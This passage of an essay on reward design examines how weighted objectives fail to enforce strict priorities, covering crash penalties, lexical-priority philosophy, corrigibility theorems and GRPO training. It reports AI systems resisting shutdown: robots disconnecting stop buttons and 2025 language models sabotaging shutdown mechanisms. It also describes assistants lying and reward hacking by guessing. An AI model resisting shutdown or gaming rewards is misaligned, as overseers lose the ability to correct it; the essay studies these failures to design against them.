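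The paper gives a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd, but this appears to be an error, since the paper's inputs and final figures fit −2342.

The roundabout reward shows how the penalties went wrong. The car earned up to 4.9 points per step of a tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a crash, so about 0.2 seconds of good driving made up for a crash. A successful trip had 250 steps, so the penalty was small compared with the reward for a whole trip, though it may have looked large compared with the reward for a single step.

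The result for CARLA is less certain. Knox and colleagues assume that collision damage runs from 0 to 1, so even a total wreck barely lowers the reward, but the simulator evidently uses much larger units. Still, the damage would have to exceed 25 million units before crashing halfway along a 1 km route scored lower than staying parked.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers by multiplying the rate for American drivers of that age by 37. A car that crashed about 2000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would have been acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards, which was for driving through a crowd. This implies that the drunk teenagers would crash about once every 2000 km.

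For the roundabout reward to favour driving over staying parked only when the car averages at least 2000 km per crash, a crash would have to score about −20 million. That distance is about 16,000 successful trips of 125 metres, and each success scores 1275 points more than staying parked.

These figures depend on assumptions, especially about route length. Under the crowd reward, a 3.8% crash risk is acceptable on a 40-metre trip. If the same three scores applied to a 10 km trip, the figure would rise from 1.02 to 256 km per crash, still far below 2000. One of the seven rewards that failed the first check was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge it by real-world standards. The audit also covers research only up to 2020, and it doesn't show what risks are acceptable under the rewards used for today's commercial cars.

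There was a practical reason for the low penalties. A car that has just started learning crashes often, and if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may learn that not driving scores best and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves.

### Prices in money

Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every objective in money, so that designers can add them without separate weights. Governments already do this for small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million for 2020.

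If a minute of delay costs the robot's operator 50 cents, a death is equivalent to 23.2 million minutes of delay. With a weight of 1 per minute, a death needs a weight of 23.2 million, which is above both Gurobi's recommended maximum and the range in which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is exact for whole numbers. A designer who rejects strict priority may therefore need a wider weight gap than one who is trying to imitate it. The weight on a death now comes from an estimate of how bad the harm is, which other people can dispute.

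Other objectives are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours lost in court or time in prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one another. The designer also has to decide whose costs count. A calculation based only on the operator's costs would leave out a pedestrian's injuries unless the operator had to pay for them.

### The philosophical argument

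Some moral theories forbid certain actions whatever the benefits. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what these theories imply when we aren't sure whether an action is forbidden. In their example, a skier is about to cause the deaths of several people, and the only way to save them is to kill the skier. Killing the skier might be permissible if the skier is endangering them on purpose and forbidden if it is an accident, but nobody knows which.

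Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory in which one consideration outranks any quantity of another. For the delivery robot, this includes strict priority of injuries over minutes. Huemer considers what a defender of such a theory could say about an action that has only some probability of causing the more serious harm:

- **Any risk counts.** The robot must then choose whichever option is least likely to injure someone, which is probably to stay in the depot. Huemer's own example is a donor who gives priority to great works of art over helping the poor. Almost any person has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training, so all the money goes to art schools.
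- **Only certainty counts.** Pushing through the crowd is then acceptable if it has a 99% chance of injuring someone and saves enough time. Almost nothing is ever completely certain, so the priority almost never applies.
- **Risks above a threshold count.** The robot ignores very small risks and gives absolute priority to avoiding larger ones. This is closer to how people behave, but it has problems when risks accumulate.

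Huemer's alternative is to give the harm a large but finite weight W and to count a probability p of the harm as p × W. A weighted reward treats an injury the same way. Huemer points out that we can still hold that rights and justice are very important and that they give way only in extreme circumstances.

The argument is strongest against a strict ranking of outcomes that no option can rule out, such as injuries on a public road. It doesn't determine the value of W, because 1000 and 23.2 million are both finite, and the difference between them matters far more in practice than the difference between 23.2 million and infinity.

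### Ignoring risks below a threshold

With a threshold, the robot could make ordinary trips and still refuse to push through a crowd, however many minutes that would save, but small risks add up over repeated trips. Suppose it ignores injury risks below 1 in 1000, and an ordinary trip carries a risk of 9 in 10,000. Each trip is acceptable, but two trips together carry a risk of about 18 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. After a thousand trips, the probability of at least one injury is 59%.

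The result therefore depends on what the designer counts as one action. A trip with a risk of 15 in 10,000 is forbidden as a whole but permitted if the robot plans it as two equal halves. Many learning systems choose a new action every tenth of a second, and almost no single action that short would exceed the threshold.

If the risks of all the robot's actions were added up, a robot that had made one trip this morning would have almost no allowance left and would have to drive much more cautiously than an identical robot that had just left the depot. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a court convicts only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. A million convictions at that standard would still include about 50 innocent people, so if the threshold applied to all trials together, the court would have to stop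 convicting anyone. A limit on average collisions a day avoids this problem because the permitted number of collisions grows with the number of days.

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, tests another version, in which the decision-maker first removes every option whose risk is above the threshold and then picks the best of those left. Suppose a doctor must treat thirty patients and has two drugs. Each patient has a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B, and the wrong drug causes harm. Giving everyone drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, so even a threshold of 95% rules it out. Giving any patient drug B instead raises that chance. The rule therefore leaves the doctor with no permitted treatment, although drug A is clearly the best choice for every patient.

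Some philosophers respond by applying the threshold to each individual's risk rather than the total. The doctor may then give everyone drug A if the threshold is above 10%. But Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. The soldier can shoot one person, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. Under such a rule, a fleet of delivery robots could injure any number of people if it spread the risk widely enough.

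Thresholds on differences in risk can also produce circular choices. Suppose the robot ignores differences below one in a million and then picks the faster route:

| Route | Injury risk per million trips | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

The robot takes B over A and C over B. But it takes A over C, because the difference in risk between them is 1.2, which is too large to ignore. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) argues that any attempt to model precaution with ranked utilities allows cycles like this, leads to paralysis or gives extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. A price avoids the cycle because it gives each route a single score. With a weight of 10 million per injury, A, B and C score −20, −16 and −12, so the robot takes C.

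Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises the further objection that such rules depend on how the designer divides up the possible outcomes. A 1-in-500 risk of injuring somebody might consist of ten 1-in-5000 risks, each to a different pedestrian. A threshold of 1 in 1000 then rules the action out if the designer treats injuring somebody as a single outcome, but permits it if the designer lists each pedestrian's injury separately.

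Lee-Stronach defends ignoring very small probabilities by arguing that people can't reason about them well, but accepts that this reason may not apply to more capable agents. If a planner can reliably distinguish a risk of one in a billion from two in a billion, it needs some other reason to ignore the difference. But absolute rules have not been clearly refuted. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that some kinds of theory with absolute prohibitions can give satisfactory answers under risk and others can't.

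### A ceiling on lesser goods

In *Axiological absolutism and risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility, which the price view also uses. In Lee-Stronach's version, saving a life is worth 10 units. Each headache cured adds some value, but less than the one before, and the total never reaches 10. Saving a life for certain is therefore better than curing any number of headaches.

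Under uncertainty, however, the lesser good can be the better choice. Suppose a donor can give $1000 to a charity that has a 1% chance of saving a life, or to one that will certainly cure enough headaches to be worth about 5 units. The first donation has an expected value of 0.1 units, so the donor should choose the second. Under this theory, a chance of curing headaches can therefore outweigh a chance of saving a life, even though no number of cured headaches can outweigh a life saved for certain.

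This is the dominance condition in another form, where the lower tiers can total at most 7097 points. A designer can therefore strictly rank outcomes that are certain and still put a price on risk. In the headache example the price is low, since even a 49% chance of saving a life has a lower expected value than the headache cures.

A ceiling also requires a decision about whether earlier benefits count towards it. Suppose the donor receives another $1000. If the earlier cures still count, more cures add only about 0.001 units, and the donor should now support the life-saving charity. If the count starts again from zero, the headaches are worth 5 units again. Paying in instalments could then change which charity is better, even if the money helps the same number of people. The robot's designer has to make the same decision about the 90-minute limit on delay. If the limit applies to each trip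 separately, the total delay over a year has no such limit, and enough late trips will outweigh an injury.

### Shutdown commands

The case for strict priority is stronger when the top objective is to obey a command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies how to design a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others, as in strict priority.

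Benavoli and colleagues first consider a score that adds the value of the task to a separate value for staying on or shutting down. The system then has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if staying on always scores higher, or to get it pressed if shutting down always does. The researchers therefore make the value depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is better when the person asks for it and staying on is better otherwise.

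Even then, a system that maximises expected utility will evade shutdown if finishing the task is worth enough. The delivery robot, for example, ignored a stop command weighted at 100 to save eleven parcels. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that evading a shutdown must be infinitely worse than complying, so they rank the shutdown instruction above every other task. They suggest that designers could similarly rank the system prompt, which contains a language model's standing instructions, above anything a user types.

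They also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models from 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. These results show that models can resist shutdown in practice, but they don't show that a finite weight was the cause, because nobody had given these models an explicit weight on shutdown to compare with the value of the task.

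People often stop a system because they think it has misjudged the situation. Unlike a strict ranking, a finite weight makes obedience depend on the same estimates they may be trying to overrule. A supporter of prices could reply that a large enough weight, such as the repaired 1183, would be sufficient. But if a software error makes the robot value a delivery at a million points instead of ten, a penalty of 1183 won't stop it.

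Obedience also avoids part of Huemer's objection. Huemer accepts that it might be reasonable to refuse any risk of breaking a rule if many actions have no chance of breaking it. Every trip might injure someone, but driving on can't disobey the button if nobody has pressed it. The robot can therefore give the button absolute priority and still make deliveries.

The difficulty returns if the robot is unsure whether it has received a command. Suppose it listens for people shouting "stop" and hears a distant noise that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being a command. Under strict priority it must halt, so on a busy street it would hardly move. With a weight of 1183 and a two-minute delay for each halt, it would stop only if the probability were above 2 ÷ 1183, or about 0.17%. A physical button or an authenticated radio signal removes most of this doubt. For spoken commands, the designer must choose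 how sure the robot has to be before the strict rule applies. With a cut-off of 1%, the robot may halt needlessly up to 99 times for each real command it obeys.

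## Whether the gaps hold when rewards add up over time

The repaired weight of 1183 on a stop command was large enough for a run of at most 90 minutes. A robot that works for years makes thousands of runs, and its return adds up the rewards from all of them. Suppose the robot can disconnect its stop button. The original weights count this as one disobeyed command, with an immediate penalty of 100 points. Without interruptions, the robot saves one minute, worth 1 point, on this trip and every later one. Whether disconnecting the button increases its total return therefore depends on the discount factor.

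If each trip is one step, saving a minute on every trip is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this comes to 10, and the robot leaves the button alone. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 100, which equals the penalty, and at γ = 0.999 it comes to 1000, ten times the penalty. The gap between tier 1 and tier 3 closes in the same way. Saving one parcel on every trip adds 10 points per step, so at γ = 0.99 it is worth 1000 in total, as much as avoiding one injury. The repaired weight of 1183 holds at higher values of γ but also fails above about 0.9992.

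The designer can restore the order by requiring one violation to outweigh a permanent loss on every lower tier. If each objective can change by at most one unit per step, each weight must exceed the sum of the lower weights divided by 1 − γ.

| Discount factor | Total value of 1 per step | Total value of 10 per step | Smallest whole-number weights for four tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1331, 121, 11, 1 |
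| 0.99 | 100 | 1000 | 1,030,301, 10,201, 101, 1 |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 10,000 | 1,003,003,001, 1,002,001, 1001, 1 |

These are powers of 11, 101 and 1001, so the weights again work like place values, with 1/(1 − γ) as the largest digit. The original weights of 1000, 100, 10 and 1 are slightly too close together even at γ = 0.9.

### Harm that comes later

The weights in the table are based on the assumption that the penalty comes no later than the gains. Suppose the robot saves ten minutes today by skipping a brake check and, as a result, injures someone 459 trips later. At γ = 0.99, the penalty of 1000 is discounted to 9.9, so skipping the check scores higher. Any finite weight has this problem if the delay is long enough. With a weight of a million on injuries, skipping the check still scores higher when the injury is at least 1146 trips away.

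Lowering γ reduces the total value of lasting gains, but it also shrinks delayed penalties faster. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1000 counts for less than 10 if it comes 44 trips later. A designer who lowers γ to protect the weight gaps gets a robot that gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen trips ahead.

If runs have a fixed length, the designer can avoid the problem by not discounting. In a run of 100 steps, a weight just above 100 outweighs a gain of 1 on every step, no matter when the violation happens. With γ = 0.99, the gains add up to only 63, but a penalty on the last step shrinks to 37% of its size, so the weight would have to be at least 172.

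### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, build the factor 1/(1 − γ) into the reward itself. They consider tasks in which a system should reach good states and avoid bad ones. In the simplest version there are three kinds of state: goals, obstacles and everything else, which they call the background. Reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the task. The rewards for the three kinds of state must satisfy

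obstacle < background/(1 − γ) < goal

The middle term is the total reward for wandering in the background forever. Reaching a goal must be better than that, and hitting an obstacle must be worse.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for each minute on the road, gets 0 for delivering, and loses 50 for a crash, which ends the trip. With γ = 0.99, staying on the road forever gives a total penalty of 100. If the delivery is 69 minutes away or more, the robot scores higher by crashing at once than by completing the trip. The three rewards are in the right order (−50, −1, 0), but they fail the condition, which requires a crash to score below −100.

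The proof looks at what happens when the system arrives one step later. A system that reaches a goal after t steps has the return

γᵗ × goal + (1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) × background

When the condition holds, taking one more step to reach a goal always lowers the return, and the same calculation shows that taking one more step to reach an obstacle always raises it. Suppose that, at every point in time, one policy is at least as likely as another to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and that it is strictly better on one of these measures at some time. Then it has a higher return. No policy can therefore beat the highest-scoring one in this way, so the highest-scoring policy is Pareto-optimal. The proof doesn't depend on the layout of the environment, so the same rewards work for any layout.

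Designers who only put the rewards in order often get this wrong. Zhou and colleagues drew 1000 random rewards for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava square, always with lava lowest and the goal highest. The resulting policy was Pareto-dominated in 90.5% of cases, meaning that some other policy was better in the sense just described. The percentage depends on the grid and on how they drew the rewards, but individual cases show the cause. One dominated reward gave −1 for lava, −0.9 for each background step and 0 for the goal. Entering the lava then gives −1, which is better than the discounted total of −1.71 for two more background steps at the grid's discount factor of 0.9.

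The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Rewards of −1, −0.1 and 1 narrowly fail it at γ = 0.9, because −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) is exactly −1, but they still produced a Pareto-optimal policy in the grid.

### More than three levels

Tasks with intermediate goals can have more levels. With rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₖ from the worst level to the best, the condition becomes

r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < rₖ/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

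Each reward must therefore be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as the next better one. From any level, the system can treat all better levels as goals and all worse ones as obstacles, which brings the problem back to three kinds of state. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a ratchet, because the system moves to better levels as fast as it can and tries to avoid worse ones.

Rewards of −1000, −100, −10 and −1 narrowly fail this condition at γ = 0.9, where the factor is 10, because −100 × 10 equals −1000 and must be greater. At γ = 0.89 the factor is about 9.1, and the same rewards meet it. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so if the best of four levels has a reward of −1, the worst must be below −1,000,000. For five levels at γ = 0.99, Zhou and colleagues give the example rewards 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505.

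Such large ranges can make learning harder. In tests with neural networks, Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, as is common. In the five-level example, this turns −5 into about −0.000001, which is hard to distinguish from the best level's 0. The team lowered γ to 0.5 in tests with many levels to keep the gaps small. Seven or nine levels then sped up learning in two of three navigation tasks, but learning in the third slowed with each increase beyond five. Even so, agents learned faster with every version than with a plain penalty of 1 per step, so the scheme is useful for training even where its largest gaps are impractical.

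### Pareto-optimality is weaker than strict priority

A level in Tiered Reward is a group of states, not an objective. The scheme assigns each state to one level rather than adding up injuries, broken parcels and minutes of delay. A designer with several objectives would first have to decide, for example, which level to give a state in which the robot is late and has broken one parcel.

The guarantee is also weaker than strict priority. Suppose a crash scores −101, which satisfies the condition at γ = 0.99, and the robot can choose between a safe 60-minute route and a 10-minute route that may end in a crash. The quick route delivers sooner and the slow one never crashes, so neither dominates and the theorem allows either choice. The slow route scores −45.3 and the quick one scores −9.6 − 91.3p, where p is the probability of a crash. The robot therefore takes the quick route whenever the crash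 risk is below 39%.

Zhou and colleagues accept this, since they propose being indifferent between policies when neither dominates. A designer who isn't indifferent must also set the size of the penalty. With a reward of −1,000,000 for a crash, the robot would accept a crash risk of up to about 1 in 25,000 to save the 50 minutes.

### Five objectives for a corrigible agent

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses weight gaps to rank objectives rather than states. A corrigible agent meets the same requirements on shutdown as the system that Benavoli and colleagues study, and it builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands. Nayebi models this as a game in which an assistant can carry out an action directly, wait for a person to approve it, or shut itself down. The assistant and the person may each know things that the other doesn't. The assistant's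 score is a weighted sum of five objectives, which Nayebi calls utility heads:

| Objective | Value in one round |
|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting down unasked |
| Switch access | 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing, and as low as −1 otherwise |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
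| Low impact | 0 if the assistant leaves a set of side goals as achievable as before, and as low as −1 otherwise |
| Task | Anything from −B to B |

If the weights are w₁ to w₅ in this order, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, tells the truth and has no avoidable impact, provided that

- W1: w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅
- W2: w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅
- W3: w₄ > 2Bw₅ ÷ |c_min|

Here c_min is the smallest nonzero penalty that the low-impact objective can give. These are forms of the one-decision dominance condition. The factors of one half appear because deference and truthfulness can change by 2, while low impact can change by only 1. w₂ does not appear because an assistant that waits never interferes with the switch.

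With weights of 10,000, 1000, 100, 10 and 1, and B = 1, W1 requires 10,000 to exceed 106 and W2 requires 100 to exceed 6, so both hold easily. W3 also holds if c_min is −1, because 10 exceeds 2, but it fails if c_min is −0.1, because 10 would have to exceed 20. In that case, the assistant loses only 1 point for the mildest side effect but may gain up to 2 points on its task.

A value of −0.1 is plausible. The low-impact objective averages over the side goals, so with ten yes-or-no side goals, ruining one gives a penalty of 0.1. Adding more side goals makes the mildest penalty smaller. The designer could raise w₄ above 20, and Nayebi also suggests rounding each penalty up to a multiple of some minimum size. With a minimum of 0.25, W3 only requires w₄ above 8, but the assistant then treats a trivial side effect as seriously as a much larger one.

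### The condition for many rounds

Nayebi's theorem for repeated decisions adds up the weighted score over many rounds with a discount factor. It uses three margins, each of which is the least that the assistant can gain within one round by correcting one kind of violation:

- acting without approval or shutting down unasked: 2w₁ − 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
- lying: 2w₃ − w₄ − 2Bw₅
- causing avoidable impact: |c_min|w₄ − 2Bw₅

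The theorem assumes that every margin exceeds

2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + Bw₅

For the weights above, with c_min = −1, the margins are 19,788, 188 and 8, and S is 11,111. The smallest margin exceeds the limit only if γ is below about 0.00036. A reward in the next round then counts less than 1/2,000 as much as the same reward now, so the theorem covers only an assistant that gives almost no weight to future rewards.

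No choice of weights helps much. Low impact has the smallest of the four safety weights, so w₄ is less than S/4. The third margin is below w₄ but must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), which is more than 8w₄γ/(1 − γ). So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. The other two margins lower this limit to 1/11, because they require w₃ to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ) and w₁ to exceed twice that amount. With c_min = −0.1, the same argument from w₄ < S/4 gives a limit of 1/81.

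Wider gaps lower the permitted discount factor because they increase the sum of the weights much faster than they increase the smallest margin. The table assumes B = 1 and c_min = −1.

| Weights | Smallest margin | Sum S | γ must be below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2100, 1100, 1050, 1020, 1 | 1018 | 5271 | 0.088 |
| 81, 27, 9, 3, 1 | 1 | 121 | 0.004 |
| 10,000, 1000, 100, 10, 1 | 8 | 11,111 | 0.00036 |
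| 100,000,000, 1,000,000, 10,000, 100, 1 | 98 | 101,010,101 | 0.0000005 |

In the best row, the deference weight is about twice each of the other three safety weights, which are nearly equal. The only large gap is between the safety weights and the task weight.

Nayebi revised the paper in November 2025, and the version published in workshop proceedings in February 2026 has the same condition. In an appendix with the full proofs, Nayebi states that weights can satisfy it for any γ below 1/3 when c_min is −1. The proof raises one weight at a time and checks only that weight's margin, but raising a weight also raises S, which makes the other two requirements harder to meet. At γ = 0.2, for example, w₄ would have to be more than half of S, even though three other weights are larger.

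For higher discount factors, the appendix recommends reward clipping, which caps rewards at a fixed size. If the total reward per round must lie between −M and M, correcting a violation can gain at most 2M in that round. The theorem would then require this gain to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is impossible once γ reaches 1/2. Clipping can also erase the gaps, since a limit of 100 reduces penalties of 10,000 and 1,000 to the same value.

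The theorem also covers assistants that have learned their objectives imperfectly or plan imperfectly. With no errors, the probability of a violation is zero. Otherwise the bound on it includes a factor of 1/γ, which is at least 11, for each further round. After ten rounds the bound is at least 2.6 billion times as high as for one round, so it soon exceeds 1 and is no longer informative.

### Whether the limit lies in the proof or in the design

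Most of the limit comes from how the proof handles later rounds. To show that an assistant gains by correcting a violation, Nayebi changes a single action and leaves the assistant's rule for later rounds as it was. Nayebi then assumes that every later reward could drop from the highest possible value to the lowest. In effect, the proof allows for a case where asking for approval today leads the assistant to lie and evade its off-switch in every later round.

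A different comparison avoids this assumption. Suppose the assistant can always wait, tell the truth and avoid any impact, in every round. We can then compare an assistant that commits a violation with one that behaves identically up to that moment and safely ever after. The safe assistant has the highest possible value on all four safety objectives from then on, so it can fall behind only on the task, by at most 2Bw₅ per round. The violation therefore never pays if

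w₄ > 2Bw₅ ÷ (|c_min| × (1 − γ))

This condition is W3 with the right-hand side divided by 1 − γ. The other safety weights are larger than w₄, so they need no further conditions. When c_min is −1, the weights 10,000, 1000, 100, 10 and 1 satisfy this condition for every γ below 0.8, whereas the theorem's condition holds only for γ below 0.00036. For γ = 0.99, w₄ must be above 200.

At γ = 0.99, the weights in this example are too close together. An assistant could cause one irreversible side effect for a penalty of 10 and gain up to 2 points on its task in every round, for a discounted total of up to 200.

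The comparison also fails if the assistant can't always satisfy all four safety objectives. For example, an approved action or a truthful answer may have unavoidable side effects. Suppose one lie incurs a 200-point penalty but prevents a low-impact penalty of 10 in every later round. At γ = 0.99, those later penalties add up to about 1000, so lying scores higher. The designer then needs wide gaps between the safety objectives as well. Nayebi suggests that future methods could widen the gaps automatically as γ approaches 1. That would help here, but it would make the theorem's own condition harder to satisfy.

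### Remedies for long horizons

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticised earlier proposals because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. A designer can prevent this by capping the total of the lower tiers. If the robot can lose at most 90 points for delay over its whole life, it can gain at most 90 by disconnecting the stop button, so a penalty of 100 is enough at any discount factor. But a robot that is five minutes late on average reaches the cap after 18 trips and then has no reason to hurry. The learning algorithm must also track the running total, because the penalty for another minute of delay depends on how many points the robot has already lost. Capping each trip separately is easier but, like Nayebi's limit of B per round, lets the total keep growing.

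Multiplying the delay penalty by 1 − γ keeps some incentive to hurry. At γ = 0.999 each minute would then count for 0.001 points, and saving a minute on every trip would be worth 1 point in total. This widens the gap by a factor of 1000, so four tiers would again need weights above a billion.

Capping rewards does not help if the system can rewrite its own reward. Nayebi proves that if an available action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one, no single reward function can meet all the criteria for corrigibility in every task. The weighted sum of five objectives is also a single reward function, and Nayebi relies on designers to hard-code it.

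Ending the episode after a violation prevents the system from profiting from it later, but it can backfire when most rewards are negative. If the robot is five minutes late on average, its future delay penalties total 5000 points at γ = 0.999. If disconnecting the stop button ends its run for good, the robot loses 100 points but avoids up to 5000 points in delay penalties. The designer can raise the penalty for disconnecting the button above 5000, which is the obstacle condition from Tiered Reward, or reward the robot for each delivery. With 10 points per delivery, each trip earns 5 points on average, and ending the run forfeits 5000. If episodes end only in training, the robot never learns what to do after a violation, even though in the real world it will still be on the street after one.

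When a violation lasts as long as its benefits, the best remedy is to penalize it at every step. If the robot loses 100 points for each trip with the button disconnected, the total penalty at γ = 0.999 is 100,000 points and the time saved is worth 1000. The ratio is 100 to 1 for every discount factor, so the designer doesn't need larger weights.

This works less well for an injury, which happens in a moment. The designer could subtract 1000 points for each injured person on every trip from then on, which at γ = 0.99 equals a single penalty of 100,000. But in a run with a fixed end, an injury on the last trip would lose the robot only 1000 points, so the penalty would discourage injuries much less towards the end. A single large penalty that depends on the length of the run is better in that case.

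The designer has to penalize delayed harm when the robot makes the decision that causes it. If skipping a brake check creates a 1-in-50 risk of an injury, the designer can subtract 1000 ÷ 50 = 20 points as soon as the robot skips the check. That penalty outweighs the ten minutes saved, no matter how many trips later the brakes fail. However, the designer has to know the risk in advance.

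## Whether the gaps survive training

So far we have mostly assumed that training finds the highest-scoring policy, so the designer only has to check which policy that is. But developers train language models on samples of the models' own responses, and two features of this process can cancel the effect of a large weight. The model may earn the more important reward too rarely for its weight to matter, and popular training algorithms rescale rewards before using them.

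### Rewards that are hard to earn

Suppose a developer trains a model on maths problems and pays 1000 points for a correct answer and 1 point for a short one. These weights satisfy the dominance condition, because a correct answer always outweighs a short one. But the model can't simply choose to be correct. It can work through the problem, which takes a long response and succeeds with probability ρ, or it can guess in a few words, which always earns the point for brevity. If no response earns both rewards, working has an expected reward of 1000ρ and guessing has an expected reward of 1. With a weight of w₁ on correctness and w₂ on brevity, working is better only if

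ρ × w₁ > w₂

With weights of 1000 and 1, working beats guessing only when ρ is above 0.001. On a problem that the model solves once in 5000 attempts, working earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores higher. Under strict priority, working would be better whenever ρ is above zero. A low probability had the same effect in the delivery robot example, where a one-in-a-hundred risk of injury reduced a penalty of 1000 to 10 on average.

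The developer can't solve this by measuring ρ once, because ρ differs between problems and changes as the model learns. One set of weights has to cover every problem, and those weights fail first on the hardest ones.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study a simplified model that also allows some responses to earn both rewards. Let η be the probability of such a response. Guessing always earns the easy reward and earns the main one with probability η. Working earns the easy reward with probability η and the main one with probability η + (1 − η)ρ. The expected advantage of working over guessing is then

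(1 − η)(ρ × w₁ − w₂)

A larger η makes the difference smaller but never changes its sign. So correctness needs no less weight when short correct answers exist.

With equal weights, guessing has the higher expected reward whenever ρ and η are below 1. Li and colleagues prove that a standard algorithm then converges to guessing from any starting point, if each update equals its average. The shift toward guessing can take a long time to appear. In one calculation, working starts at 45% of responses and succeeds 90% of the time, guessing starts at 5%, and the other responses earn nothing. Working becomes more common at first, so a developer who checked only the early results would see steady improvement. Guessing takes over later, reaching 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates.

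### How GRPO rescales rewards

The algorithm in that calculation is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and many developers now use to train language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight or sixteen. GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group:

score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

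Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. With group standardisation, the developer doesn't need to train a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

Suppose seven of eight responses have a reward of 0 and the eighth has a reward of −d. The mean is −d/8 and the standard deviation is d/√8, so the eighth response has a score of

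−(7d/8) ÷ (d/√8) = −7/√8 ≈ −2.47

The size of the difference, d, cancels. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives this result for differences of 0.01 and 0.5, and it is the same for 1 and 1000. Some versions of GRPO calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and get −2.65, but d cancels there too.

If a developer trained the delivery robot this way, a run that injured someone would score −2.47 in a group of otherwise perfect runs, and so would a run that arrived one minute late in another such group. The weights of 1000 and 1 affect training only when injuries and delays occur in the same group.

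The table applies this to the maths problem. In the first group, one response is correct but long, one is a short wrong guess, and six are long and wrong. The second group has one short wrong guess and seven long wrong responses.

| Weights on correctness and brevity | Correct answer, first group | Short guess, first group | Long wrong answer, first group | Short guess, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
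| 1 and 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 2.47 |
| 9 and 1 | 2.46 | −0.08 | −0.40 | 2.47 |
| 1000 and 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 2.47 |

Raising the weight on correctness from 1 to 9 helps considerably in the first group, but raising it from 9 to 1000 adds little. The second group has no correct answers, so the weight makes no difference there and GRPO trains the model to guess. If the model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 43% chance of containing no correct answer. At 1%, the chance is 92%.

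### A weight of 1000 in a simplified model

We can work out how much this matters for a model that has already learned to guess. Suppose seven responses in a group are guesses, each worth 1 point, and one works through the problem. If it succeeds, it has the highest reward in the group and scores 2.47. If it fails, its reward of 0 is the lowest and it scores −2.47. Its average score is

2.47 × ρ − 2.47 × (1 − ρ) = 2.47 × (2ρ − 1)

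which is positive only if ρ is above one half. The weight on correctness doesn't appear. GRPO will therefore move this model back towards working only if working succeeds more than half the time, even if a correct answer is worth a million points.

A model that usually works through problems is safer, unless its success rate is low. Suppose one response is a guess and the other seven each have a 20% chance of being correct. There is a 21% chance (0.8⁷) that all seven are wrong, in which case the guess scores 2.47. If at least one is correct and correctness has a very large weight, the guess scores about −0.5 on average. Across both cases the guess averages about 0.12, which is positive, so guessing becomes more common.

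Li and colleagues calculated the outcome of whole training runs in their three-action model, assuming groups of eight and no responses that earn both rewards. The table converts their results into the weight required for correctness when brevity has a weight of 1. In the runs that start with mostly working, 85% of initial responses work through the problem. In those that start with mostly guessing, 60% of initial responses are guesses.

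| Success rate of working | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting with mostly working | GRPO, starting with mostly guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
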